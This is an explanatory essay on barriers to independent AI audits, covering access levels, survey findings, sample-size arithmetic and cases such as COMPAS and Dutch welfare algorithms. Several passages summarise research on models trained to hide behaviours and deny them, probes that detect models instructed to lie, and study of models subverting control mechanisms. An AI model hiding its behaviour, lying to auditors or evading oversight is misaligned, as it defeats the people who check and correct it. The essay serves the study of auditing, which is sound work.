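# Obstacles to independent audits of AI systems: access, scope and pay

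## What a third-party audit is and what auditors say stands in the way

An AI audit evaluates an algorithmic system against stated criteria and reports the findings to someone who can use them, such as the system's owner, a regulator, a court or the public. The system might be a tool that ranks job applicants, a score that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend, or a large language model. The organisation whose system the auditor examines is the auditee. Companies audit their own products and hire consultants to do it, but some of the best-known findings of bias came from reporters, academics and civil-society groups that the company never invited. These outsiders often cannot get access to the system, the owner can narrow the questions they may ask, and much of their work is unpaid.

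### Who does the auditing

The definition above follows *Who Audits the Auditors?* (Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini, 2022), the first comprehensive survey of the field. The paper sorts audits by the auditor's relationship to the auditee. In a first-party audit, a company's own staff examine its system. Amazon, for example, was reported in 2018 to have dropped a hiring algorithm after an internal review found that it discriminated against women. In a second-party audit, a contractor examines the system. The researchers Wilson and Mislove, under contract to the candidate-screening company pymetrics, examined its code and tested how it performed on deliberately biased data. In a third-party audit, an outsider with no contract with the auditee examines the system. The standard example is the newsroom ProPublica's 2016 investigation of a risk score that the company Northpointe sold to predict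 reoffending. ProPublica showed that the score wrongly flagged Black defendants as likely reoffenders more often than white defendants.

In *AI auditing*, Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024) also define external auditors as those who have no contract with the company they audit. They write that these auditors choose their own targets, based on what worries the people they serve, but struggle to get information and may face retaliation from the company once they publish.

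Not everyone uses the words this way. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) defines a third-party auditor as an ostensibly independent body engaged to do an audit, usually against standards set beforehand. One of its examples is a non-profit that Facebook itself engaged to assess the human-rights effects of its entry into Myanmar. By that definition, ProPublica's work is oversight but not, by convention, an audit. Raji co-wrote both 2022 papers, so the difference reflects unsettled vocabulary, as the second paper acknowledges, rather than a dispute between rival groups. *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (Terzis, Veale and Gaumann, 2024) drops the three-way typology to match the wording of European and British law.

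Companies benefit from how loosely the term is used. When pymetrics marketed the Wilson and Mislove study as a "third-party audit", many researchers objected in an open letter, because the company had funded the study and several of its employees were co-authors. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) uses "third party" for assessors who sign non-disclosure agreements. OpenAI offers to pay these assessors, and it reviews and approves what they publish. The contract excerpts at the end of the document call the assessor "Supplier". In November 2026 the company brought in staff from four outside organisations, who, according to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, will "independently evaluate" its models and safeguards. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) calls this a "third party evaluator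 program", although OpenAI redacts confidential information before the assessors publish.

From here on, "third-party" means that the auditor has no contract with the company being audited. An evaluator who works under an agreement with the company is a second party, even if they decline payment, as some of OpenAI's assessors do. An embedded evaluator works inside the company with access close to an employee's. These labels indicate only whether the company had a say in the work, not how good the work is.

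### What the auditor can see and may ask

Suppose a bank's model gives each loan application a score between 0 and 1, and the bank approves anything above 0.5. An auditor with black-box access can only submit applications and see the yes-or-no answers, so an applicant who scored 0.49 looks the same as one who scored 0.03. Grey-box access adds some internal information, in this case the scores, so the auditor can tell how close each applicant came to approval. White-box access lets the auditor examine the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and its activations (the intermediate values it computes on the way to an answer). With those, the auditor can try to trace what lowered a score.

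Grey-box access is a broad category. With a language model, it can mean reading the reasoning the model writes out before it answers, which OpenAI has let several outside groups do. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that the company now wants assessors to have "grey box access" when they test whether its safeguards withstand attempts to bypass them. *Access Denied* (2025) also describes "outside-the-box" access, meaning documentation, methodology and the company's internal evaluations. A third-party auditor may start with no access at all, not even black-box access, because nobody outside the bank can type made-up applicants into its internal software.

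An audit's scope is the set of questions, systems, dates and materials it may cover. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a fairly typical agreed scope. Six people from Apollo, a group that tests models for deceptive behaviour, will work within OpenAI for four months. They will investigate whether models try to subvert the mechanisms meant to keep them, or their successors, under control. They will look for this in training, in evaluations and in OpenAI's internal use of the models, and will examine whether anyone reading a model's reasoning could detect it. The scope excludes other reasonable questions, such as whether the same models give bad medical advice.

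An audit finding applies only to what the audit covered. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, argue that a finding should be tied to one version of a system, in one use, with one population of users, and that the record should list whatever the auditor left out. If a company updates its hiring tool in June, a clean result from March needs to be rechecked. Who sets the scope also matters. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends that auditors define their own measures and criteria instead of "simply validating companies' preselected approaches". Third-party auditors already have that freedom in principle, but in practice the scope tends to shrink to whatever data they can get.

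### The 2022 field scan

The scan by Costanza-Chock and colleagues is still the best baseline for what auditors complain about. They catalogued 438 people at 189 organisations who did audits or closely related work, interviewed ten leading figures, and surveyed contacts at all 189. Of the 152 respondents, 56 had taken part in an audit; the others included advocates, researchers and a few regulators.

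The two barriers the auditors ranked highest were getting an auditee to agree to an audit and the cost of doing one. Half of the interviewees also mentioned cost, and several said companies were reluctant because they feared legal liability.

That ranking pools every kind of auditor, so it is hard to apply to outsiders. A consultant needs a willing client, whereas ProPublica did not need Northpointe's consent. The only third-party auditor interviewed was a journalist who scrapes data (collects it automatically from websites) and who named the law as the biggest barrier. An unwilling company hinders this kind of auditor mainly by withholding access.

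No first-party auditor in the survey reported lacking necessary access to data or to technical parts of the system, but 58% of second-party auditors and 50% of third-party auditors did. The paper gives no denominators for these figures. Sixteen respondents had worked as second parties, so the 58% must be seven out of twelve, the only fraction of sixteen or fewer people that rounds to that figure. Eleven had worked as third parties, and half of eleven is not a whole number, so at most ten of them answered and the 50% represents at most five people. One changed answer would have moved that figure by at least ten percentage points.

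So the difference between 58% and 50% doesn't support any conclusion. The gap between insiders and everyone else looks more reliable, and it is expected, since employees already have access. It is more surprising that having a contract seems to have helped so little. Contractors complained about access roughly as often as people with no agreement.

The survey also asked what auditors needed and did not get. Forty-three answered, again with all types pooled:

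| What the auditor lacked | Auditors (of 43) |
|---|---|
| A commitment from the auditee to address problems within a set time | 28 (65%) |
| Power to require changes before the system goes into use | 23 (53%) |
| Reports of harm from after the system went into use | 18 (42%) |
| The system's outputs or decisions | 17 (40%) |
| Ability to publish a report | 16 (37%) |
| Technical inputs to the system | 15 (35%) |
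| Contact with the people who built or deployed it | 10 (23%) |

Black-box access provides outputs, yet 17 of 43 auditors did not have the outputs they needed. The top rows concern what happens after the audit. Similarly, 80% of auditors had recommended changes that the auditee did not make. An auditor with one ignored recommendation in a whole career counts toward that 80%, so the figure does not measure how often companies ignore advice.

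Half of the third-party auditors said they always disclose their results, while 30% of first- and second-party auditors said they could do so half the time or less. Third-party auditors therefore keep the right to publish, though with less access they may have less to report. When the researchers asked 43 auditors for a link to their audit process, only seven supplied any documentation and four linked to results. Several said that agreements with clients prevented them from sharing it.

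The survey is a decent guide to what troubled mostly American professional auditors at the time, but it reached only eleven third-party auditors, so it is a poor guide to how common each problem is among them. Ninety of the 152 respondents were in the United States, and the researchers concentrated on professional auditors and did not systematically include community-led audits. The survey also predates ChatGPT, so it barely covers the evaluators who now test language models before release.

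### What has come since

No survey from 2025 or 2026 seems to have put the same questions to a comparable group, and the newer work is smaller or has a different aim. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) draws on interviews that Ojewale and colleagues held with 35 auditors, and focuses on the shortage of tools, the lack of standard measures and weak legal protection for independent auditors. Of the evaluation experts interviewed for *Audit Cards* (2025), two pointed out that companies grant access to proprietary models voluntarily, and three said that the timing of an audit often clashes with commercial pressure to release quickly. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025) lists ten interviewees, including five who worked at for-profit companies and one at a civil-society organisation, so it adds little evidence about outsiders.

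Two other sources fit the survey's finding about access. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) reports that companies typically give external evaluators limited model access, technical information and time. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026) reviews audits of AI systems integrated into larger ones and finds that nearly three quarters take an internal approach. It suggests that developers and managers may do so much of the auditing because they have access to the system. If so, access affects who becomes an auditor, and a survey of working auditors would miss people who gave up for lack of it.

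### How the obstacles feed one another

Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, note that more data or computing power may make an important audit possible even when the company resists opening its model, but somebody has to pay for them. Auditors also build many of their own tools, and in the 2022 scan only 7% said they used a standardised framework and set of tools. In other fields, from finance to nursing homes, every audit system that Raji and colleagues surveyed had some way to give auditors confidential information.

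An auditor short of money or access has a reason to accept both from the company, along with its terms. OpenAI pays assessors directly or gives them credits for using its models, and says that no payment depends on the result. The confidentiality clauses probably matter more than the money. Under the published excerpts, the outputs of unreleased models and anything the assessor produces by using them are confidential, and the assessor must get written approval before publishing research.

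The same company has also given assessors models with fewer safeguards, along with written reasoning that no outsider could have obtained, so an agreement can deepen an audit while limiting what the auditor may do with it. But the auditor does not control this access. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examined twelve African evaluation projects and found that evaluators who designed their own tests, but did not control the computing, funding and model access those tests ran on, never achieved more than partial independence. This is partly true by definition, because independence, as the paper defines it, includes being able to carry on without a provider's approval. Still, an evaluator who needs access to the next model has a motive to avoid questions that might lead the provider to refuse it.

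Kalkar and colleagues conclude that the leading AI companies largely control what evaluators assess, who does the testing, who pays and what the public can read. A narrow scope may help keep access scarce. In the 2022 survey, 89% of respondents agreed that companies do not act on ethical problems with AI unless they face public pressure. If an audit leaves out an awkward question, or the auditor cannot publish the answer, the company faces less of that pressure and has less reason to give the next auditor access.

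## How much access an audit needs

Black-box access can be enough to find out whether a hiring tool accepts men and women at different rates, if the auditor can submit plenty of applications. If the tool accepts 50% of men and 45% of women, a small sample could easily miss the difference or show women being accepted at a higher rate.

By convention, researchers accept a 5% risk of reporting a gap that does not exist (the significance level) and want an 80% chance of detecting one that does (the power). The standard formula for the number of test cases in each group is then:

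n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two acceptance rates. An observed gap must be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero to be significant at the 5% level, and the 0.84 is the extra margin that gives an 80% chance of reaching that threshold. The expression in square brackets measures how much yes-or-no answers vary between applicants. For rates of 50% and 45%, this is 0.25 + 0.2475 = 0.4975, and the squared gap is 0.05² = 0.0025. So n = 7.84 × 0.4975 ÷ 0.0025, or about 1,560 applications per group. If the tool accepts 48% of women instead, the squared gap falls to 0.0004 and the auditor needs about 9,800 per group.

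An auditor can avoid much of this work by choosing the inputs carefully. Suppose the auditor submits each application twice, changing only the applicant's sex, and the tool always gives the same answer to the same application. Only the pairs with different answers are informative. If six pairs differ and all six go against women, the result is statistically significant, because six coin tosses all land the same way only about 3% of the time. If the tool changes its answer in 5% of pairs, always against women, then about 160 pairs give an 80% chance of finding at least six. But this method only tests whether changing the applicant's sex changes the answer, so it would miss a tool that ignores sex and marks down career breaks.

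Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, treat audits as hypothesis tests. The starting assumption, for example that a tool accepts two groups equally often, works like a legal presumption, and whoever disputes it carries the burden of proof. If a regulator started from the opposite presumption, the company would have to produce the thousands of test cases needed to rebut it. Cen and Alur conclude that every auditor should get at least black-box access, partly because the resulting evidence is clearly about the system itself and the same test works whatever is inside. They concede that this access cannot reveal what the developers intended or whether they followed good practice.

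The formula assumes that the system stays the same throughout the test. *Frontier AI Auditing* reports that this assumption fails for commercial language models when companies update a model midway, which invalidates earlier results, or swap in a weaker version without notice when demand is high. Companies also set very low limits on how fast an outsider can send queries. At 100 queries a day, the two groups of 1,560 would take a month, and the two groups of 9,800 would take more than six months.

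### Trading access against data and computing power

Companies resist deeper access to protect trade secrets and personal data, so it matters how much that access helps an auditor. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal and colleagues measured this in three simulated audits. In each, they varied at the same time how far into the model the auditor could see, how many queries the auditor could make, and how much computing capacity the auditor could use.

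The researchers simulated the auditor with a "probe", a small neural network trained to carry out the audit, and used its size to represent computing capacity. At the lowest level of access, the probe received only the model's answer. At the next level, it received the raw score or word probabilities behind the answer. Higher levels gave it access to the model's hidden layers, the stages of calculation between input and output, starting with those nearest the output. The researchers ran every combination 64 times.

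The simplest of the three tasks was to estimate a fairness gap, the difference between a system's average decisions for two groups. The researchers trained 1,650 small classifiers on invented data with five input features, one of them group membership. They rewarded some classifiers for treating the groups differently and penalised others for it, which produced a wide range of gaps. The probe used between 4 and 100 queries per estimate, half from each group.

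More queries cut the average error by 0.04 to 0.10, at least for probes with 10,000 parameters or more, and a larger probe cut it by 0.02 to 0.10. Access to the classifier's internals cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because a fairness gap is a difference between two averages of the classifier's outputs, which an auditor with black-box access already has.

These probes were trained with information that a real auditor lacks. One large probe, which the paper describes as "quite accurate" with 100 queries and no access to the classifier's internals, had trained on 1,155 similar classifiers whose true gaps the researchers knew. A plain comparison of 50 answers from each group could not reliably detect the five-point gap in the hiring example, because its standard error is about ten percentage points when acceptance rates are near 50%.

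The results were very different when the probe had to detect a dishonest company. In this test, the company answered a query with the model's response to a different input. To make the swap hard to detect, the researchers chose a similar input that got the opposite decision with about the same confidence. They measured success by AUROC, the probability that the probe gives a randomly chosen falsified response a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen honest one. A score of 0.50 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

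With predictions alone, the probe scored about 0.50, however many queries or parameters it had, because a bare yes or no contains no trace of the input that produced it. Averaged over all the data and computing budgets, access to the raw score added 0.08, the last hidden layer added 0.06, the middle layer added almost nothing, and the first hidden layer, which is closest to the input, added 0.05. With all of this access, the probe scored roughly 0.69 and was still a weak detector, though results improved with up to about 100 queries per model.

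The amount of access needed also depends on how carefully the company cheats. In an earlier version of the experiment, the researchers swapped in the nearest input with the opposite decision, without matching confidence. Those inputs tended to be close to the classifier's decision boundary, so the raw score alone gave near-perfect detection. A real company might also falsify the inner values it hands over. Goyal and colleagues argue that faking many layers consistently is harder than flipping an answer, but they did not test this kind of falsification.

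Their last task was to detect lies by four openly available language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. The transcripts came from an existing benchmark. In each one, a user asks whether a statement is true, and hidden instructions tell the model either to answer truthfully or to deceive. A reply counts as a lie if the model was told to deceive and wrongly answered a question it otherwise gets right. The probe received the question and the reply but not the instructions.

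With 100 transcripts and one hidden layer, the probe scored 0.92 on average, slightly better than the 0.90 it reached with 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers. With 3,000 transcripts and one hidden layer, it scored 0.98. Access to one hidden layer added 0.13 on average, and each additional layer added 0.01 or less. With the reply text alone, the probe scored 0.91 on Google's Gemma but 0.78 on Mistral, where extra transcripts could make up for the missing layers. An access rule that suits one model may therefore require too much or too little access for another.

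These scores all come from testing probes on the kind of lie they were trained on. On other kinds, such as a model denying that it knows something when a user states a harmful purpose, the average score with full access and the most data fell from 0.99 to 0.67. The Llama and Mistral probes did no better than chance on one kind, in which a model picks a different answer from the one it gives under neutral conditions. With hidden layers available, more training data made performance on new kinds of lie slightly worse on average. The probes may have partly learned to recognise the effect of an instruction to lie, which would not help them detect lies that arise in other ways. An auditor rarely knows in advance what kind of lie to look for, so 0.67 is probably the more realistic figure.

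Goyal and colleagues do not claim that these rates of exchange hold generally. Two of the three audits used small classifiers trained on synthetic data, and the third used benchmark transcripts with correct labels. Many of the reported curves also show the best of the 64 runs, which makes the probe look better than it usually is, although a better auditing method might do more with the same resources. I would not use the paper to set a minimum number of queries, but the contrast between tasks is large and has a plausible explanation in each case.

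### Questions that outputs cannot settle

Black-box testing suits averages, such as a fairness gap, better than rare failures. If an auditor sends n queries and sees no failures, they can be 95% confident that the failure rate for such queries is below about 3/n. (If failures occur at rate p, the chance of seeing none is (1 − p)ⁿ, which drops to 5% when p is about 3/n.) After 1,560 queries without a failure, the rate could therefore still be as high as about one in 520. To rule out a failure that occurs once in a million queries, the auditor would need about three million, and even then the result would hold only for queries like the ones they sent. A backdoor, which makes a model misbehave only when it meets a particular trigger phrase, could go undetected in any number of tests that leave out the phrase.

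Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that queries can show that a failure exists but not that there are none. They add that black-box auditors cannot test a model separately from the filters around it, and that a company that knows the tests can adjust the answers without fixing the flaw. Auditors also cannot rely on a language model's own explanation of a decision, because such explanations often do not match how the model reached it.

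White-box access gives the auditor other methods. The auditor can use gradients, which show how a small change to an input would shift the output, to search for inputs that cause failures instead of guessing. Fine-tuning, or training the model a little further, can bring back harmful abilities that safety training has only suppressed. An auditor can also look for information inside the model. Casper and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that might flatter users according to their politics. A black-box auditor can only collect conversations and look for flattery. With white-box access, the auditor can test whether any classifier can recover the user's politics from the model's internal values. If none can, that is better evidence that the model will not behave this way.

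Casper and colleagues also want auditors to have outside-the-box access, including to training data and source code. This can reveal where a problem came from. It can also help answer questions that concern the data more than the model's behaviour, such as whether a developer trained on copyrighted books.

Cen and Alur agree with Casper and colleagues that black-box access is not always sufficient, but the two papers differ over how much more access an audit needs. Cen and Alur think that access to the whole development process is often unnecessary, because an audit that regulators can repeat across many systems cannot depend on the details of each one. Casper and colleagues want deeper access whenever the stakes are high enough to justify closer scrutiny. Their paper surveys techniques and does not compare auditors with different access on the same task. Three of its authors worked at Apollo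 Research, whose evaluators would benefit from the access it recommends.

Marks and colleagues made a more direct comparison in 2025 with an auditing game, in which teams investigated a language model with a hidden objective. According to Goyal and colleagues' summary, a team with the model's weights and training data uncovered the objective, while a team that could only query the model did not. This supports Casper and colleagues, but it is one game with one model. Because the successful team had both the weights and the training data, it is also unclear which made the difference.

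Later evidence from many more models is less favourable to white-box tools. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 language models to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or secret loyalty to a country, and to avoid admitting it. An AI agent then investigated each model with different sets of tools, and succeeded if any of its ten guesses was right. With ordinary chat alone, it succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The three best tools were all black-box and raised this to 58.0%, 53.2% and 51.6%. White-box tools helped on some of the easier models, where average success rose from 40.2% to 46.9%, but one meant to push the model's internal state towards honesty cut overall success to 22.3%.

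The three successful black-box tools did things a member of the public can't do in a chat window. One made the model continue raw text outside the chat format, another had it write the user's next message, and the third supplied the opening words of its reply. Each used a second AI model to generate a varied batch of prompts. Without the second model, the same techniques did no better than ordinary chat. An auditor may therefore gain more from good software and control over the prompt format than from access to the model's activations.

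None of the 13 tool configurations in *AuditBench* included the training data, so its results do not contradict those of the auditing game if access to the data made the difference there. The agent also used some tools poorly, sometimes failing to draw the right conclusion from relevant evidence, so a more capable investigator might get more out of white-box access. Most of the researchers were Anthropic staff or on its fellowship programme, and AI companies have an interest in findings about how much access auditors need.

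Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, found that the value of white-box tools depends on the flaw. (A model organism is a model that researchers train to misbehave so they can test auditing methods on it.) They audited 163 models that each had one of three planted medical biases: diagnosing rheumatoid arthritis in women, recommending aggressive treatment for young patients, or recommending low doses for Asian patients. All three white-box tools helped an AI auditor find the racial bias, but one made it worse at finding the age bias. Black-box audits did better on models that mentioned the bias in their written reasoning.

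Wang and colleagues also warn that planting a flaw can damage a model in other ways, and that this damage is related to how well the tools work. Results from such models may therefore not apply to commercial ones. If the best tool depends on the flaw, an auditor looking for an unknown flaw also cannot say beforehand how much access will be enough.

### When the auditor gets data instead of the system

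Many auditors of public-sector systems cannot send queries. They work from records that the owner releases, often after removing details to protect privacy. *Access Denied* tests how this affects a fairness audit. The study trained one model to predict reoffending, using records of 25,835 people on parole in Georgia, and another to predict public health insurance coverage, using survey records of 221,702 people in New York State. It measured racial disparities on intact audit data, degraded the data in five ways, and checked how often the new estimates fell within the original 95% confidence interval. It repeated this over 100 random splits of each dataset.

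The simulated auditors had one of three kinds of access. Some received only totals for each group, showing how many predictions of each kind were right and wrong. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights used similar totals to investigate a childcare-benefit fraud algorithm, and those totals served as evidence of indirect discrimination in legal proceedings. Other auditors received individual records with the model's predictions, as ProPublica did. The rest had records without predictions and had to build their own copy of the model.

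Totals remained reliable even after the researchers applied differential privacy, which adds random noise to published figures so that nobody can tell whether a particular person is in the data. Lowering a setting called epsilon adds more noise. At an epsilon of 0.05, each count is off by about 20 people on average, which hardly matters in a dataset of many thousands. But if 1,000 people are spread over eight counts (two groups with four kinds of result each), the average count is only 125. Consistent with this, samples above 5,000 gave reliable estimates in simulations at an epsilon of 0.05, while a sample of 1,000 needed about 0.5.

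Estimates from individual records were more fragile. Cutting the sample by 70% reduced the share of estimates within the original interval from 100% to 68%. In one case, the model slightly disadvantaged Black defendants, but more than 10% of samples of 1,000 people, and 25% of samples of 500, would have led an auditor to report that it slightly disadvantaged white defendants. By the formula at the start of this section, an auditor with 500 people in each group and rates near 50% can reliably detect only gaps of about nine percentage points or more.

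Missing information could distort an audit as much as a small sample. When the researchers deleted just 1% of the values of the five most important features, and only for the disadvantaged group, 72% of estimates stayed within the original interval. The figure fell to 25% for auditors who had to rebuild the model. Removing whole features also distorted the results, after five to seven of the least important ones in the parole data and after two or three in the insurance data. These distortions arise when auditors run the incomplete records through the model themselves. If the owner supplies the original predictions, deleting other columns does not change the measured gap.

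An estimate outside the interval could still show a disparity of roughly the right size, so it did not always lead to a wrong conclusion. Synthetic data was worse. It consists of artificial records that a program generates from the statistical patterns in real ones, to be used in their place, and it understated every disparity in the real data. Data from PrivBayes, a widely used generator, suggested equal treatment every time, even when the real disparity was large. A company that offers synthetic records to protect privacy could therefore unintentionally make a biased system look fair.

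Auditors who rebuilt the model could match the other auditors only with more data. In the parole case, they needed a sample about 160% larger to get 90% of estimates within the original interval. They also needed to know the type and configuration of the owner's model, which an uncooperative owner is unlikely to tell them.

Real audits are often harder than these simulations. The simulated auditors knew everyone's race and true outcome, compared only two groups, and usually faced one defect at a time. The researchers also created their high-disparity cases by reassigning people's race. They estimate that even with good data, an auditor needs at least several hundred people in each group, which is hard to find for smaller groups such as older Black women.

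### Matching access to the question

The labels black-box, grey-box and white-box are too coarse to show what access an auditor needs. For example, *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* counts some fine-tuning as grey-box access, while Casper and colleagues count it as white-box. The first paper also classes access to a version of the model without safety training as black-box, because the auditor still sees only outputs. Access to that version can matter a great deal, because if the public product refuses to explain how to make a weapon, the auditor cannot tell whether the model is unable to explain it or has been trained to refuse.

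Time also limits what auditors can do, whatever their level of access. According to the same paper, evaluators with three weeks or less can usually find only obvious problems, because they cannot design new tests or rerun failed ones. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI suggests at least 20 working days for most model evaluations, but outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week.

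The table gives the least access that could answer each question, assuming enough time and a system that does not change during the audit.

| Audit question | Least access that can answer it | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Do two groups get different acceptance rates? | Black-box access, or accurate totals for each group | About 1,560 cases per group for a five-point gap near 50% |
| Does the system react to a person's sex or race alone? | Black-box access with freedom to choose the inputs | Misses bias that works through other features |
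| Do error rates differ between groups? | Totals of right and wrong predictions for each group | Totals cannot explain the difference |
| Did the company falsify the model's answers? | Raw scores for a crude swap, hidden layers for a careful one | The company may falsify those too |
| Is a language model's reply a lie? | Reply text for some models, one hidden layer for others | Much weaker on unfamiliar kinds of lie |
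| Does a model have a hidden behaviour? | Sometimes black-box access with control over the prompt format | The best tool in *AuditBench* missed it in 42% of runs |
| Does safety training conceal a dangerous ability? | A version without safety training, or permission to fine-tune | A failed attempt does not prove the ability is absent |
| Is the model free of rare failures or backdoors? | White-box access improves the evidence, but no level settles it | Nobody can test every input |
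| Why did the model reject this applicant? | White-box access | Methods for interpreting models are still imperfect |
| Did the developer use unlawful or harmful training data? | The training data and records of how the developer chose it | Access to the model alone is not enough |

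## Auditing a system without the owner's help

An outsider without access to a system can still collect evidence of what it does. Public agencies keep records of their systems' decisions, anyone can test a system that runs on a public website, and the people a system scores or pays often have copies of their own results. Some owners also publish the rules their systems use.

### Public records: ProPublica and COMPAS

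When a public agency uses a scoring system, a reporter can request the scores under a public-records law. To compare the system's mistakes across groups, the reporter then needs to match the scores with separate records of what happened to the same people.

*How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (Larson, Mattu and colleagues, 2016) explains how ProPublica audited COMPAS, a reoffending score sold by Northpointe, without the company's help. The sheriff's office in Broward County, Florida, supplied the scores of 18,610 people assessed in 2013 and 2014. The reporters kept the 11,757 assessed before trial. They downloaded about 80,000 criminal records from the county clerk's website and matched them to the scores by name and date of birth. They checked 400 cases at random and found errors in 3.75%. The sheriff's records also gave each person's race, which auditors of private companies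 can rarely obtain.

The main comparison covered 7,214 people over two years. The reporters treated a medium or high score as a prediction of rearrest.

| Result over two years | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Not rearrested, but scored medium or high | 805 of 1,795 (45%) | 349 of 1,488 (23%) |
| Rearrested, but scored low | 532 of 1,901 (28%) | 461 of 966 (48%) |
| Scored medium or high, and rearrested | 1,369 of 2,174 (63%) | 505 of 854 (59%) |

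ProPublica based its accusation of bias on the first two rows. Northpointe replied that the score was fair because it was calibrated, meaning that people with the same score were about equally likely to reoffend, whatever their race. The third row roughly supports the claim of calibration.

Both could be right, because the error rates depend on how common rearrest is in each group. Let p be the share of a group that is rearrested, t the share of those people whom the score flags, and v the share of flagged people who are rearrested. The share of the group that is correctly flagged is then p × t, and the share wrongly flagged is p × t × (1 − v) ÷ v. Dividing by the share who are not rearrested gives the false-positive rate:

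false-positive rate = p ÷ (1 − p) × (1 − v) ÷ v × t

Suppose that in each of two groups, 60% of the people a score flags are later rearrested, and the score flags 60% of those who are rearrested. If half of the first group is rearrested, its false-positive rate, the share of people not rearrested who were flagged, is 40%. If 30% of the second group is rearrested, its rate is only 17%, although flagged people are equally likely to be rearrested in both groups. In ProPublica's data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants were rearrested. Alexandra Chouldechova, and separately Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan, proved in 2016 that when rearrest rates differ between groups, an imperfect score cannot in general have both equal error rates and flags that are equally reliable.

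So the dispute was largely about which mistakes matter. If a judge keeps someone in jail because of a high score, and that person would not have reoffended, they have good reason to care about the first row. Neither side could measure reoffending directly, so both relied on arrests. If police arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct, the comparison has the same bias.

Because ProPublica published its data, others were able to find a mistake in it. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) showed that the reporters had kept some rearrested people whom they could not have followed for a full two years, but dropped similar people who were not rearrested. This inflated the overall rearrest rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. The error also affected the third row of the table, but barely changed the false-positive and false-negative rates.

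ProPublica couldn't tell from the records why the scores differed. COMPAS drew on 137 questions, none of them about race. Northpointe told ProPublica that the formula included education and employment, but kept the calculations secret. A question about a parent's imprisonment, for example, might have contributed to the gap, but ProPublica couldn't test this by removing the question and recalculating the scores.

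Other records can reveal the reasoning behind a system. For *Calculated Need* (Osman, Paul and Weil, 2025), researchers at the non-profit Upturn asked US states for the rules they use to decide who qualifies for publicly funded home care. Minutes from Nebraska show that contractors told officials they could tighten eligibility if they wished, and one official replied that wrongly refusing people was the greater worry. Test queries would not have uncovered that conversation. But agencies also withhold a great deal. Washington, DC, cited copyright when it declined to post its assessment questionnaire online, while the vendor sold the questionnaire with a manual for $71.95.

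### When the records include the model

Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom based in the Netherlands, got much further in Rotterdam. From 2017 to 2021 the city used a machine-learning model to rank about 30,000 welfare recipients by their risk of fraud. For an investigation published with WIRED in 2023, the reporters used freedom-of-information requests to obtain the model file and its list of 315 inputs. They also found training data on 12,707 past investigations, which the city had accidentally left in files it released.

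With the model on their own computers, the reporters could change one detail of an invented person and see how the score changed. This let Lighthouse isolate the effect of a single input, which ProPublica could not do because it had only the scores of real people, who differ in many ways at once. Women, parents and people who struggled with Dutch tended to get higher scores. The training data was another possible source of error. It covered people the city had chosen to investigate rather than a random sample of recipients, so the model may have learned from the suspicions of earlier officials.

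Amsterdam was more cooperative. For a 2025 investigation with MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw, the city shared several versions of a model called Smart Check and data on how it had assessed real applicants. Smart Check used 15 characteristics, deliberately excluding sex and nationality, to select welfare applications for closer review. An early version wrongly flagged people with a non-Dutch nationality more often than Dutch citizens. The developers reduced the gap by reweighting the training data, giving some past cases more influence than others.

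The city then tried the model on about 1,600 real applications in 2023. This time it wrongly flagged Dutch citizens and women more often, and it worked no better than the caseworkers. Amsterdam abandoned it. An auditor who saw only the reweighted model's results on old cases would probably have judged it a success. The reporters learned otherwise because the city let them compare versions and see the live results, which it had no obligation to do.

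### Test accounts and matched cases

If the public can use a system, auditors can open accounts and pose as particular kinds of user. They write the questions beforehand, submit them from each account, save the answers and grade them against fixed criteria. They can also use the paired test for job applications, with accounts that differ only in a trait such as age.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, tested ChatGPT for *Fake Friend* (2025). Its researchers registered three accounts as 13-year-olds and asked about self-harm, eating disorders and drugs. They also sent each of 60 prompts 20 times through OpenAI's interface for software developers, and judged 53% of the 1,200 answers harmful.

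This is good evidence that the safeguards often failed on these prompts, but weaker evidence about anything broader, because sending a prompt 20 times shows how consistent the answers are, not how the model handles other questions. If every prompt always got the same kind of answer, the effective sample would be 60, and the margin of error would be about 13 percentage points instead of 3. The researchers also chose the prompts for their risk, so the 53% does not measure how often teenagers' conversations go wrong. The developer interface does not give the model the user's age, and the group would have needed matched adult accounts to find out whether ChatGPT protects children better than adults.

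OpenAI also replaced the model that the group had tested, releasing GPT-5 in the week the report came out. In October 2025 the group put the same 120 prompts to both models and counted 63 harmful answers from GPT-5 and 52 from its predecessor. Chance could easily explain that gap if each model had answered different prompts. Because they answered the same ones, the strength of the evidence depends on how many prompts drew a harmful answer from only one model. The evidence that GPT-5 was worse would be strong if 11 prompts did so only with GPT-5 and none only with its predecessor, but weak if the counts were 41 and 30.

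### Scraping

Scraping suits websites that give a different answer for each address, product or search. The auditor writes a program that submits thousands of inputs, stores the responses and joins them to other data. The site's owner may forbid this in its terms of use, block the program or threaten to sue.

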